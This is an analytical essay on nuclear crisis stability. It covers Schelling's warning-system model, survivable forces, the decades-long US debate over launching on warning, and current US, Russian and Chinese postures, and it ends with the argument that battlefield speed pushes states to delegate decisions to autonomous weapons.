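When h is 1.5, side 1 does better with the fast system whichever system side 2 has. The same is true for side 2, so both choose the fast system and get 0.849, though both would have got 0.922 if neither had chosen it. In this prisoner's dilemma, the chance of war rises from 7.8 to 15.1 per cent without either side becoming more hostile.

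When h is 0.5, the slow system is best whatever the rival does. A fast rival still lowers side 1's value from 0.922 to 0.872, but copying the rival would lower it further, to 0.849. The two columns have the same sensors, error rates and rival speeds, and differ only in the stakes of a surprise attack.

In the narrow range between these cases, where h is about 1.35 to 1.41, each side does best to choose the same system as the other. The choice is then an assurance game, and two sides that trust each other can both stay slow.

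At h = 1.5, a fast system gives side 1 only a small advantage against a slow rival. Side 1 loses 0.037 because peace becomes less likely. It gains 0.017 because side 2 is less likely to catch it off guard, and 0.022 because its own mistaken attacks sometimes catch side 2 off guard. The second gain, more than half of the total gain, is questionable. Schelling assumed, for convenience, that an attack launched on a false alarm is as likely to achieve surprise as a planned one, but a hurried attack may well go worse.

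Using the same h for the winner's gain and the loser's loss is also hard to justify, since losing a nuclear force could be a catastrophe even if destroying one brings little benefit. Suppose victory is worth no more than simultaneous war, but being caught by surprise means a loss of 4. The fast system is still best for each side, and both would still prefer that both be slow (0.861 against 0.820). But if the loss from being caught is more than about 9, both are better off fast. The fast systems make war more likely, but this is now outweighed by the reduction in each side's chance of being caught, from 1.5 to 0.7 per cent. In the model, therefore, haste is better for both sides when a surprise attack would be far worse than any other kind of war.

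Schelling simplified the problem by fixing a single period and asking how likely a false alarm was within it, but in practice false alarms can occur every year. If the chance of launching on a false alarm is 1 per cent in each period, the chance of at least one such launch over twenty periods is 18 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the chance rises to 64 per cent. A fast system that seems worth the risk in a short crisis may therefore not be worth keeping permanently.

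### Why the two sides cannot simply agree to relax

If the two sides are equal, each is as likely to catch the other off guard as to be caught, and these outcomes cancel out, leaving only the chance of peace, (1 − P)², which is highest when B is zero. Schelling concluded that two equal sides restricted to identical warning systems should agree to have none. In the worked example, this would give each side 0.941, since only the 3 per cent outside risk would remain.

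The agreement fails if h is 1.5. Without warning systems, every surprise attack on an unprepared side succeeds, and since success is worth more than peace, both sides attack. To avoid this, each side must be able to recognise a little over a third of attacks and must accept the false alarms that come with it. The agreement is also less attractive if one side is more erratic than the other. The steadier side has more to fear and may want some warning, so the more erratic side might have to compensate it for giving up its warning system.

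A larger difficulty is that neither side can check the other's settings. An inspector can count radars, but R and B also depend on how long officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will take in an emergency. A government can promise to wait longer and then break its promise. That may lead to war, and the other side would have no court in which to claim damages afterward.

Schelling therefore resorted to changes that the other side could see, as he had with the matrix. Both governments could reduce their own forces' ability to attack, and could also spend more on warning systems that raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks.

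But a better sensor can make both sides worse off. Suppose h is 1.2 in the worked example. Both sides do best to stay slow, and each gets 0.922. Engineers then reduce the false-alarm risk of the fast system from 5 to 3 per cent and leave the slow system unchanged. The fast system is now the best choice whatever the rival does, so both sides adopt it and each gets 0.885. The improvement therefore raises the chance of war from 7.8 to 11.5 per cent. A reduction to 1 per cent would have left neither side worse off, but the smaller reduction leads both to adopt a system they were previously right to avoid.

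Schelling blames innovations that "raise the marginal cost" of reliability, but his formula implies the opposite. The danger comes from sensors that can add reliability with fewer extra false alarms, because governments then choose a higher level of reliability.

### Weapons that do not need to go first

These bargains all take the stakes of a surprise attack as given, but Chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict* is about reducing them. If a force can survive a first strike, the attacker gains less and the victim loses less, so h falls. In the worked example, this was enough to make the slow system the best choice even against a fast rival.

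Schelling compared an unstable balance to an Old West gunfight. The survivor can truthfully say that the other man was about to kill him in self-defence, so he had to kill him in self-defence. His opponent could have said the same had he won. Neither would have this excuse if a wounded man could always shoot back, even though the guns would be just as deadly.

Like accurate missiles, weapons too exposed to survive an attack and retaliate reward striking early. They give their owner a reason to act on an ambiguous warning, and the enemy can infer that the owner expects to strike first. At the other extreme, a country with missiles on a submarine that nobody can find loses nothing by waiting to fire them. Schelling admitted that most weapons fall somewhere between these extremes and that banning everything useful in a first strike might leave too little to retaliate with. He suggested that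 negotiators start with the most exposed weapons.

Schelling concluded that the United States should be glad if the Soviet Union also had submarines that American forces could not find, because a Soviet government confident that it could retaliate would have less reason to strike in a panic. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet navy found a way first, but should hope that none existed to be found. He described a stable balance of terror as a modern version of the exchange of hostages, in which whole populations were hostages without leaving home.

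Schelling's calculations about missiles led to a result equally unwelcome to supporters of disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets.

- If the country has 200 missiles, one attacker for each leaves about 100, so the enemy needs just over 200.
- If it has 400, one attacker for each leaves 200 and a second leaves 100, so the enemy needs just over 800.
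- If it has 800, the enemy needs three attackers for each, or just over 2,400.

An enemy facing 200 missiles can threaten them with roughly the same number, but one facing 800 needs three times as many as its victim has. Such a build-up would be harder to hide or to complete before the victim noticed. Schelling concluded that a treaty limiting missiles might be more stable if it allowed more of them, and that an arms race does not always make war more likely. He called the calculation greatly simplified. It assumes that the attacker fires all its missiles together, or at least cannot see which targets it has missed and fire at them again.

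### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Survivable forces are the right remedy only if countries can build them, and Wohlstetter's RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that this would be difficult. Wohlstetter disputed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

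Survival was only one of six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear. It had to

- operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
- destroy its targets even if the enemy had built shelters.

A weapon that easily overcomes one obstacle may fail at another. Submarines are hard to destroy, but their crews may never receive the order to fire, because the enemy can jam long-distance radio or destroy the headquarters that sends the order. Spreading bombers over more bases forces an enemy to use more missiles, but a squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years could be destroyed by a missile costing sixteen million. Even after allowing for misses, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage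 at about ten to one. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which Wohlstetter wrote with Henry Rowen in 1959, held that neither many missiles in strengthened shelters nor a smaller number in constant motion would be enough alone.

Wohlstetter also acknowledged that alertness, dispersal and mobility protect a force against deliberate attack but make accidental war somewhat more likely. He called this a "very unpleasant interaction". As a safeguard, he preferred that bombers turn back unless they receive a further order. Under the opposite rule, bombers continue unless someone recalls them. If a false alarm then sent hundreds of aircraft towards the Soviet Union and one radio failed, a single bomber would go on alone and start the war. He thought repeated false alarms would make this almost certain. Missiles could not turn back, so he expected governments to demand better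 evidence and take longer before firing them.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling agreed that a force could be prone to accidents but denied that this made it equally prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air may cause more crashes, but a government that sees a strange signal on its radar need not decide at once, because some of its bombers are already safe. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote, so a force that allows more time for the decision may be safer even if it has more accidents. This argument is persuasive for a crash in the owner's own territory, but less so for an accident that sends a weapon towards the enemy, because the enemy then has to decide as well.

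Both men wanted survivable forces, but the argument was also useful to people who simply wanted more weapons. When an Air Force magazine reprinted the RAND paper in 1959, its editor introduced it as a case for deterrent strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter had said that people who wanted to match the enemy weapon for weapon misunderstood the problem, and that deterrence depended on how much could strike back after an attack.

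### Preparations that force a decision

*Arms and Influence* extended the argument from weapons to all preparations for war. Schelling wrote that military technology that rewards haste in a crisis also rewards war itself (quoted in Athenarium). His main historical example was the mobilisation of 1914. In passages that Isegoria reproduces, he describes how railways let the European powers move whole armies to the frontier within days, on timetables too intricate to interrupt safely. A country took the same steps to defend itself as to attack, so its neighbours could not tell which it intended. Russia could mobilise against Austria alone without threatening Germany, but it could not then switch to full mobilisation, so mobilising only partially would have exposed it to a German attack.

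Schelling asked what would have happened if the same countries, with rulers who had the same ambitions and fears, had been islands. An invader would have had to cross a hundred miles of rough water under fire and then supply an army by sea. The defender would have had the advantage, and even an aggressor would have preferred to goad its enemy into attacking first.

Some nuclear preparations, like the railway timetables, create pressure to act quickly because a country cannot sustain them for long. Bombers that take off on a warning are safe only while their fuel lasts. When they return, their crews are tired, the aircraft need maintenance, and the force is easier to destroy than before the alarm. Early missiles had a similar problem because their refrigerated fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. A leader who orders such preparations may soon have to choose between attacking and becoming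 more vulnerable. Sending people to shelters creates the same pressure, because they can stay for only a few weeks and the move may convince the enemy that an attack is coming.

Even when both governments want to stand down, neither may dare to go first, because the other could then attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended that they work out in advance how to stand down together and have observers ready to confirm quickly what each was doing. In a crisis, a government that is not preparing an attack may badly need to prove it, and might welcome foreign inspectors it would never admit in normal times.

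Better warning can protect forces that could not survive an attack, as long as they launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. Schelling saw warning and survivability as partial substitutes, since either can deter an attack. They also compete for money and call for opposite behaviour when a doubtful signal arrives. A government that depends on warning must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing its forces. The official dispute over launch on warning centres on this choice. A government whose forces can survive an attack has time to check the signal. Its enemy knows this and can take time to check its own signals too. If both sides have such forces, Schelling wrote, they can adopt the rule "When in doubt, wait."

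In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) proposed a force that was deliberately slow to react, good at waiting out a crisis and poor at starting a war. He expected it to cost more than a fast one. A government could begin building it alone, but he thought the policy worked better if the rival followed it, because a rival that builds for sudden attack increases the temptation to build a fast force in reply. Governments might manage this without a treaty, each continuing only while the other did, as they already did with limits on where their bombers flew. But a rival could easily mistake a large increase in spending on submarines and communications for preparation for war, so the government would have to explain its reasons clearly.

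### When survivable weapons stop being survivable

The remedy depends on technology that may not last. In the worked example, if a new sensor finds the submarines or a new missile destroys the shelters, h rises again and the reason for haste grows with it.

In Schelling's missile arithmetic, an enemy whose shots each have a 50 per cent chance of destroying a missile needs just over 2,400 missiles to reduce a force of 800 to below 100. At 80 per cent the enemy needs about 1,175, and at 90 per cent about 780, which is fewer than the victim has. The attacker could also put several warheads on each missile, as both superpowers did from the 1970s. With three warheads apiece, each with a 50 per cent chance, 800 missiles could destroy as many targets as 2,400 single-warhead missiles. A large force of fixed missiles is therefore reassuring only while the enemy's missiles are inaccurate and carry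 one warhead each.

Schelling wrote in chapter 10 that if an enemy could hit anything it located and destroy anything it hit, safety would have to come from movement and concealment. That would conflict with inspection, since an inspector who can confirm that missiles are not about to launch can also report where they are. In the 1960 essay, he gave the example of a "friendly warning satellite" that appears a year later as an aid to surprise attack. He was unsure whether scientific discoveries would make retaliatory forces safe whatever the other side did, or make them easier to destroy than to protect. In the second case, he had "only a hope" that cooperation could stop the trend.

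Schelling's remedy still has merit, partly because a retaliatory force can deter an attack without being invulnerable. To cut 800 missiles below 100, an attacker has to destroy more than seven-eighths of them before they can fire, so a sensor that can find half of them does not remove the deterrent. This matters for recent claims about using AI to track submarines and mobile missiles, because following nearly all of them at once is much harder than finding one submarine.

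Reacting faster is also a poor substitute for lost protection, because it too depends on sensors. It reduces the chance of losing the force on the ground but increases the chance of launching by mistake, and it gives the rival a reason to react faster as well. New hiding places or more secure communications reduce what either side loses by waiting. A government whose forces have become vulnerable may have to rely on warning while it repairs them, but it still has reason to make the repairs, because reacting faster does not remove the vulnerability.

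Some strategists worried instead that if both sides had survivable forces, the Soviet Union might not believe an American threat to defend Europe with nuclear weapons. Neither side could disarm the other, so the threat would amount to one of mutual suicide. Schelling conceded that the threat of unlimited retaliation would lose credibility, but he thought smaller reprisals could still deter. In *Arms and Influence*, he even allowed that some instability could be useful, since passengers inclined to squabble may behave better in a canoe than in a more stable rowing boat.

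## The case for launching on warning and the case against it

Launching on warning lets a government use missiles that could not survive an attack, but it requires the government to act on sensor data alone. American officials argued about this trade-off for decades, mostly in secret, and the National Security Archive has since published many of their papers.

### Empty silos as a deterrent

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the president's science advisory committee, briefed President Eisenhower on missile warning. He doubted that the United States could shoot missiles down and saw more promise in infrared sensors that could detect Soviet missiles as they rose, which would give American crews time to fire their own missiles before losing them. Two years later the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator in writing that even the fifteen minutes' warning from radar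 would give officials enough time to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles.

Missiles soon became fast enough to launch on warning. In late 1962 the Air Force began to install Minuteman, a missile that can wait in its silo for years. The Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that the first twenty could launch in thirty seconds on normal alert.

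By 1970 American officials expected the Soviet Union to put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles, which would threaten the Minuteman silos. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary who was then negotiating arms limits with Moscow, thought that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". He conceded that launching on warning was not a "sure tactic", and he did not recommend it as doctrine.

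Brown's argument holds even if the Soviet Union is unsure whether the United States would launch. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an attack would destroy 90 per cent of the missiles still in their silos, and that Soviet planners see a 30 per cent chance that all the missiles will have been launched before it arrives. They must then expect an average of 37 per cent of the missiles to escape, instead of 10 per cent.

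Some supporters of launch on warning wanted fewer weapons. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes how Senator William Fulbright promoted it as an alternative to building missile defences. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised several presidents, also defended it. He considered launch under attack as an answer to the vulnerability of Minuteman in a 1979 *International Security* article, and he saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence.

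Other supporters wanted the United States to have the ability to launch on warning without committing to use it. In 1975 Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND recommended that the United States develop the means to launch under attack, so that no enemy could assume the missiles would still be in their silos when its warheads arrived. But they advised against announcing such a policy, and they did not think saving the missiles was important enough to justify depending on launch under attack. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Henry Kissinger and Pentagon leaders preferred to leave Moscow uncertain about what the United States would do. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that seeming irrational to Moscow on this point did the United States no harm.

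### Doubts inside the government

A 1960 planning study by the staff of the National Security Council doubted that the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone. At about the same time Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, found a contradiction in the case for a new NATO missile force. The general in charge wanted missiles that could survive an attack but also react two to five minutes after a warning. Smith asked why a force that could survive needed to react instantly.

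McNamara's own position is unclear. According to a witness, a general justified a proposed warning satellite to him by saying it would make launch on warning possible. McNamara replied furiously that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive. This is one person's later recollection, and it is hard to reconcile with McNamara's letter to the senator. It is more consistent with his decisions. In 1962 he refused to deploy the satellite, partly because stronger silos had made early warning less important.

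False alarms from the sensors of the period were good evidence against launching on warning. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected the new warning satellite to do far better, with perhaps one false alarm a year. Even at that rate, a government that kept its missiles ready for decades would have to recognise dozens of false alarms correctly, each within minutes.

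Paul Nitze, a veteran official who took a hard line on Soviet power, said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he feared the United States might "be forced" into it if its silos became vulnerable. As he saw it, the country could instead acquire a first-strike capability of its own, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines.

Keeping Moscow uncertain was also riskier than its supporters acknowledged. In Schelling's terms, they wanted the Soviet Union to believe that R, the chance that the United States would react in time to a real attack, was high. But that belief also implies a high B, the chance that the United States would react to a false alarm. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, objected to Brown's proposal for a similar reason. He thought it might encourage one side or the other to act hastily in a crisis.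 Gerard Smith, by then leading the arms talks, accepted that Soviet uncertainty had some deterrent value but thought it even more dangerous for the Soviets to misunderstand American policy.

The strategist Herman Kahn doubted that the threat to launch on warning would deter an attack. An enemy might fool the sensors, or might not believe that a president would start a nuclear war on evidence that could be wrong. He suspected that many quick-reaction schemes were a façade in which "the buttons are not really connected".

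### How the option entered the war plan

President Carter's Pentagon studied launch under attack in 1978. Its analysts agreed that a credible ability to do it might strengthen deterrence, but they rejected it as a substitute for making the missiles safer from attack. A president and every possible successor would need to understand the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. The president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

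Brown, now defense secretary, approved the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. His guidance called for a version using only land-based missiles by 1981 or 1982, but military planners had added one to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan, by 1 October 1979.

In a memorandum that autumn, William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, urged that the government cancel the option. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the American missiles had begun. He also objected that the option aimed many of its missiles at Soviet silos, which would be empty if the Soviet Union had just fired from them. And if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first attack would destroy many of the second's warheads. The memorandum probably went no further than his superior.

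Odom's point about empty silos is a problem for the argument from deterrence, because launching on warning saves the missiles but does not ensure that they have anything useful to destroy. Brown and others had proposed military targets away from cities, such as bomber bases, but the officials who reviewed American targeting for Carter noted that the existing plan for land-based missiles had not been designed to meet any specific objective. A threat to fire these missiles quickly may still deter an attacker, who cannot be sure where they will go, but it is less help in deciding what a president should do once deterrence has failed.

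President Carter's directive on nuclear targeting, PD-59, required plans for launch on warning but did not make it American policy. President Reagan's directive, NSDD-13, said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. Bombers, which a commander could recall, had to be ready to take off on warning. Nevertheless, during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the launch-under-attack option, which made it one of the major attacks in the war plan.

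### Thirty minutes, step by step

A Russian land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Most published timelines divide this period into warning, decision and launch, but they differ in how long each stage takes. The table follows Ford's account of estimates by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of launch on warning. The warning crew's figure of less than two minutes comes from *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). The other divisions within the first ten minutes are approximate.

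| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The missiles rise, and satellites detect the heat of their engines |
| 2 to 4 | A warning crew judges whether the signal is real and reports it |
| 4 to 10 | Commanders compare other sensors, set up a conference and give a threat briefing |
| 10 to 20 | The president learns the options, consults advisers and decides |
| 20 to 30 | The order goes out, crews check it and the missiles leave |
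| 30 | The first warheads land |

Delays and briefings can easily use up most of the president's ten minutes. If checking the warning and reaching the president take three minutes longer than in the table, and advisers need four or five minutes to explain the options, only two or three remain to weigh them, which is Lewis's estimate. Nobody else has to agree to the order, and the president cannot cancel it once the missiles have launched.

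The largest disagreement is about the last stage. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, once allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the order and another eleven for the crews to carry it out. The eleven minutes included a deliberate delay so that no crew would launch before all were ready. Blair replied that by the early 1970s, when he served, launching took three minutes at most. With the first ten minutes unchanged, the president would have five minutes on the company's figures and seventeen on Blair's.

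Some of the estimates also measure different things. Falcone and colleagues allow five minutes for the launch sequence, whereas RAND's 1975 estimate of seven minutes runs from the president's decision until the missiles reach high altitude. The later endpoint matters because a missile is still vulnerable just after it leaves its silo. In 1968 American bomber and missile planners worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to stop the missiles from getting away.

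Missiles from a nearby submarine leave much less time. In 1981 Pentagon officials examined an attack that began with submarine missiles aimed at American headquarters and communications. The first strikes on the command system would come three and a half minutes after the first missile emerged from the water. The officials could find no combination of equipment and procedures that would assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. Launching on warning would not have saved the land-based missiles from this kind of attack, however quickly the president decided.

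### Whether a president could really wait

Officials in Washington have long insisted that launch on warning is an option, not a policy. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, told Congress in 1982 that it "is not and never has been U.S. policy", because a president could not make a good decision in so few minutes. Ford thinks that critics and officials are often arguing about different things, since both countries spend heavily on being able to launch quickly without committing to do so.

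Blair replied that the distinction means little if a president has no workable alternative. Submarines and strong silos might survive an attack, but the leaders, headquarters and radio links needed to direct them might not. American war plans also required the military to destroy more targets than it could if it lost the missiles in their silos. A president who waited might therefore be unable to carry out the planned retaliation, and everyone briefing the president would know it. Blair did not claim that officers would override a president who chose to wait. But *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) still called for reforms to prevent a president from "being pushed into making nuclear retaliatory decisions in haste".

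The political scientist Scott Sagan added an argument about organisations, based on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose operations follow one another too closely for anyone to correct an error. Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated. Sagan argued that American nuclear command became more prone to unexpected interactions and left less time to correct errors after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as it added computers, better sensors and the ability to launch on warning.

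Blair's argument is strongest when a country needs most of its missiles to retaliate, and weaker if a much smaller force would be enough, as Schelling assumed in his missile arithmetic. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at MIT in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a Russian first strike. They add that the surviving missiles would have fewer targets to cover, because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos. This repeats Odom's objection, but as a reason to wait.

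### Taking missiles off alert

Blair, Sagan and others proposed removing the option of launching on warning by making a quick launch impossible. A government can "de-alert" its missiles by, for example, storing the warheads separately, so that preparing to fire takes hours or days. A false alarm then cannot lead to a launch, because long before the missiles are ready to fire, the government will know that no attack came.

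In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off high alert, but Ford considers this a weak precedent. The two governments no longer wanted most of those weapons, and both kept other land and sea missiles ready to fire. De-alerting every weapon while keeping the arsenal is a harder proposal.

Opponents of de-alerting argue that it would move the pressure from the last half hour to the days before. In a serious crisis, each government would fear that the other was putting its warheads back on its missiles. The one that finished first could attack while its rival was still unprepared, so both would have reason to begin early and work fast. Ford compares this to the mobilisations of 1914, Schelling's main example of preparations that give the faster side an advantage.

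Inspection does not remove this difficulty. If each side can see the other's missiles clearly, it will know at once when the other starts to re-arm them and will hurry to do the same. If it cannot see them, it may suspect cheating and secretly keep a few missiles ready. In Ford's worst case, both governments cheat and each believes the other has not. One may then attack a rival it thinks is helpless and face immediate retaliation.

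Blair acknowledged that forces in a crisis would be "prone to breakneck re-alerting", but he expected a small number of ready weapons, together with inactive ones that the enemy could not destroy, to steady the process. This is reasonable if such weapons exist, because a race to re-alert is dangerous when the loser can be disarmed, and a country with some submarines safely at sea can lose the race without being disarmed. The opponents' objection is therefore much stronger against de-alerting everything than against de-alerting only the missiles in silos.

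As a candidate, Barack Obama promised to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". His administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected the idea, on the grounds that an adversary might have an incentive to attack before the United States finished re-alerting. It kept nearly all land-based missiles on alert, many submarines at sea, and bombers off full-time alert.

Ford proposed leaving the missiles ready but giving leaders less reason to use them on a warning, through missile defences and command systems that could survive an attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about command systems after interviewing 33 specialists and testing ideas in two exercises. They advised keeping the ability to launch promptly, which they thought was also useful for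 restoring deterrence after an enemy's limited nuclear attack and for destroying enemy weapons before they could be used. To reduce the danger of a mistake, they recommended better preparation for the president's advisers, earlier warning, and forces and communications better able to survive an attack.

The retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed a compromise called "decide under attack", which Falcone and colleagues also support. The president would decide during the warning but order the military to attack later, and could cancel the order if no warheads landed. The order would stand even if the president died or lost contact with the forces. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy or a terrorist group might fake a convincing attack and then cut communications before the president could cancel. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks the military is unlikely to adopt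 the idea because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

### Alert postures in 2025 and 2026

American missiles remain ready to launch within minutes. Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in government, writes that a president may launch on warning but is not required to, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on the option. Liang (2026) reports in *Arms Control Today* that President Trump signed a law in December 2025 requiring the United States to keep at least 400 land-based missiles "operationally available" indefinitely. The law makes it harder to remove these missiles, which create most of the pressure to launch early.

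A change in targeting may matter more than a change in alert status. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is drafting a strategy that would put less weight on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm. The association, which campaigns for arms control, had argued in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the damage-limitation requirement encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, a conclusion that follows from Schelling's account of haste. But the draft strategy would also give more emphasis to limited nuclear attacks in regional wars, which could make nuclear war more likely.

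Russian policy is harder to establish. The doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 permits Russia to use nuclear weapons, but does not require it to, if it receives reliable information about a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. The National Security Archive took Putin's remarks at a 2018 conference as a strong sign that Russia plans to strike back on warning. Specialists disagree about how old this posture is. Blair thought that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as sensors improved, whereas Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union did not have such a posture. Moscow has also built systems that would allow it to wait before retaliating, including mobile missiles, submarines, deep shelters for its leaders and silos much stronger than American ones.

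China is making progress on an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire before an enemy's first warheads exploded, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). China's satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles intended for this purpose, and says that China launched several missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024.

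China has not confirmed the Pentagon's account. Liang notes that a Chinese government paper from November 2025 mentioned improvements in early warning and "rapid response" but did not describe a plan to launch on warning. China also repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning could be consistent with that promise, but launching on a false alarm would break it.

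The Chinese paper also complicates Ford's remedy. It presents faster response as an answer to American policies that include missile defence. Beijing accuses Washington of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and offence. Defences that give an American president more time to decide may therefore lead Chinese leaders to shorten their own decision time.

### Who still has to decide

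Over these decades engineers and officers removed much of the delay before and after the president's decision. Satellites replaced radar as the first source of warning, and crews learned to launch in minutes. By the early 1980s computers had partly automated the American warning centre. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated and expects AI to change how they process, verify and present information.

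The decision to launch stayed with people, apart from a partial exception in the Soviet Perimeter system. In 1968 American planners considered "fire on warning" the best military answer to a submarine attack but called it "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have weakened the president's control. When a colleague warned Kissinger in 1975 that launch on warning was prone to accidents, Kissinger replied that the government could arrange its command system so that no missile left without presidential authority. Dumbacher writes that American policy now rules out giving the decision to a machine. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of it.

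All these officials saw speed as a serious problem, and some were willing to leave a president only minutes to think. Carter's analysts also considered what would happen if the president could not be reached in time. They proposed a system for quickly transferring the president's authority to another person, who would have to be briefed and likely to survive.

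## The argument that speed compels states to hand decisions to machines

Many writers on military AI doubt that governments can keep decisions to use force in human hands, because in a future war the enemy's decisions, as well as its missiles, may come too fast for people to answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When two forces compete, the one that decides and acts faster wins.
2. People are the slowest part of any system that includes them.
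3. Sooner or later a rival will take people out of its own system.
4. A side that keeps people in will then lose.
5. So every side takes them out, even if all of them would have preferred not to.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions that often go unstated. The benefit of the machine's speed must outweigh the harm from mistakes that a person would have caught. Each side must think losing is worse than the dangers of delegation, and must doubt that its rivals would keep an agreement not to delegate. Neither side has to be sure what its rival is doing, since a government that only suspects its rival of removing people from decisions may do the same to be safe.

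A machine can beat a more accurate person by firing first. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine identifies its target correctly 80 per cent of the time and fires at once, while the other side waits for an officer who is right 95 per cent of the time. If the first correct shot ends the fight, the machine wins 80 per cent of encounters and the officer wins 19 per cent (95 per cent of the remaining 20). However, the machine fires at the wrong thing in one encounter out of five. Commanders may accept that in the middle of a war, but in a crisis such a mistake could start one.

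Few people who make the argument welcome its conclusion. Most present it as a warning, and several want arms control to relieve the pressure on states to hand decisions to machines.

### A rival that is readier to delegate

Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, said in March 2016 that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, and would delegate decisions only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", as Altmann and Sauer (2017) report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. That October he predicted that algorithms would push the pace of combat to "machine speed" (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future*). Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the military analyst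 Paul Scharre, quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and make decisions that are bad but faster.

Work feared losing the battle by deciding too slowly. He expected a rival to delegate decisions to machines first because an authoritarian government might not share American restraint. He did not show that fast but bad decisions would beat slow but good ones, and he said that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" how to compete.

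Saxon, a contributor to the US Army War College's online journal, put the argument more bluntly in 2015. He wrote that once one side opts for full machine autonomy, an opponent who keeps people in the process might find its machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered and quickly destroyed". This assumes that some side will opt for full autonomy and that its machines will work.

Some Chinese scholars have predicted a "battlefield singularity", the point at which events move faster than people can make decisions. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green take the idea from a 2017 report by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military. The prediction shows that these scholars also see people as the slowest part of a fighting force. It is weaker evidence that China will remove people from decision-making, since scholars can foresee such a point without the army having decided to pursue it.

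Altmann and Sauer explain that a remotely controlled drone loses time sending pictures to an operator and waiting for a command. Removing that link eliminates the delay and makes the drone harder to detect or jam. They expect people to keep only general oversight and those decisions where a few seconds of radio delay and a few minutes of thought would not mean defeat. Swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves, leave the least room for human decisions, because the side whose software reacts and coordinates faster may win even with inferior aircraft.

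Altmann and Sauer also give a better reason than Work's for expecting rivals to follow. A country needs rare materials and a huge state programme to build nuclear weapons, but autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal. Anyone who can build a remotely controlled armed drone can already make it fire when it recognises a simple pattern. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Altmann and Sauer therefore think that if one leading country deploys autonomous weapons, others very probably will too.

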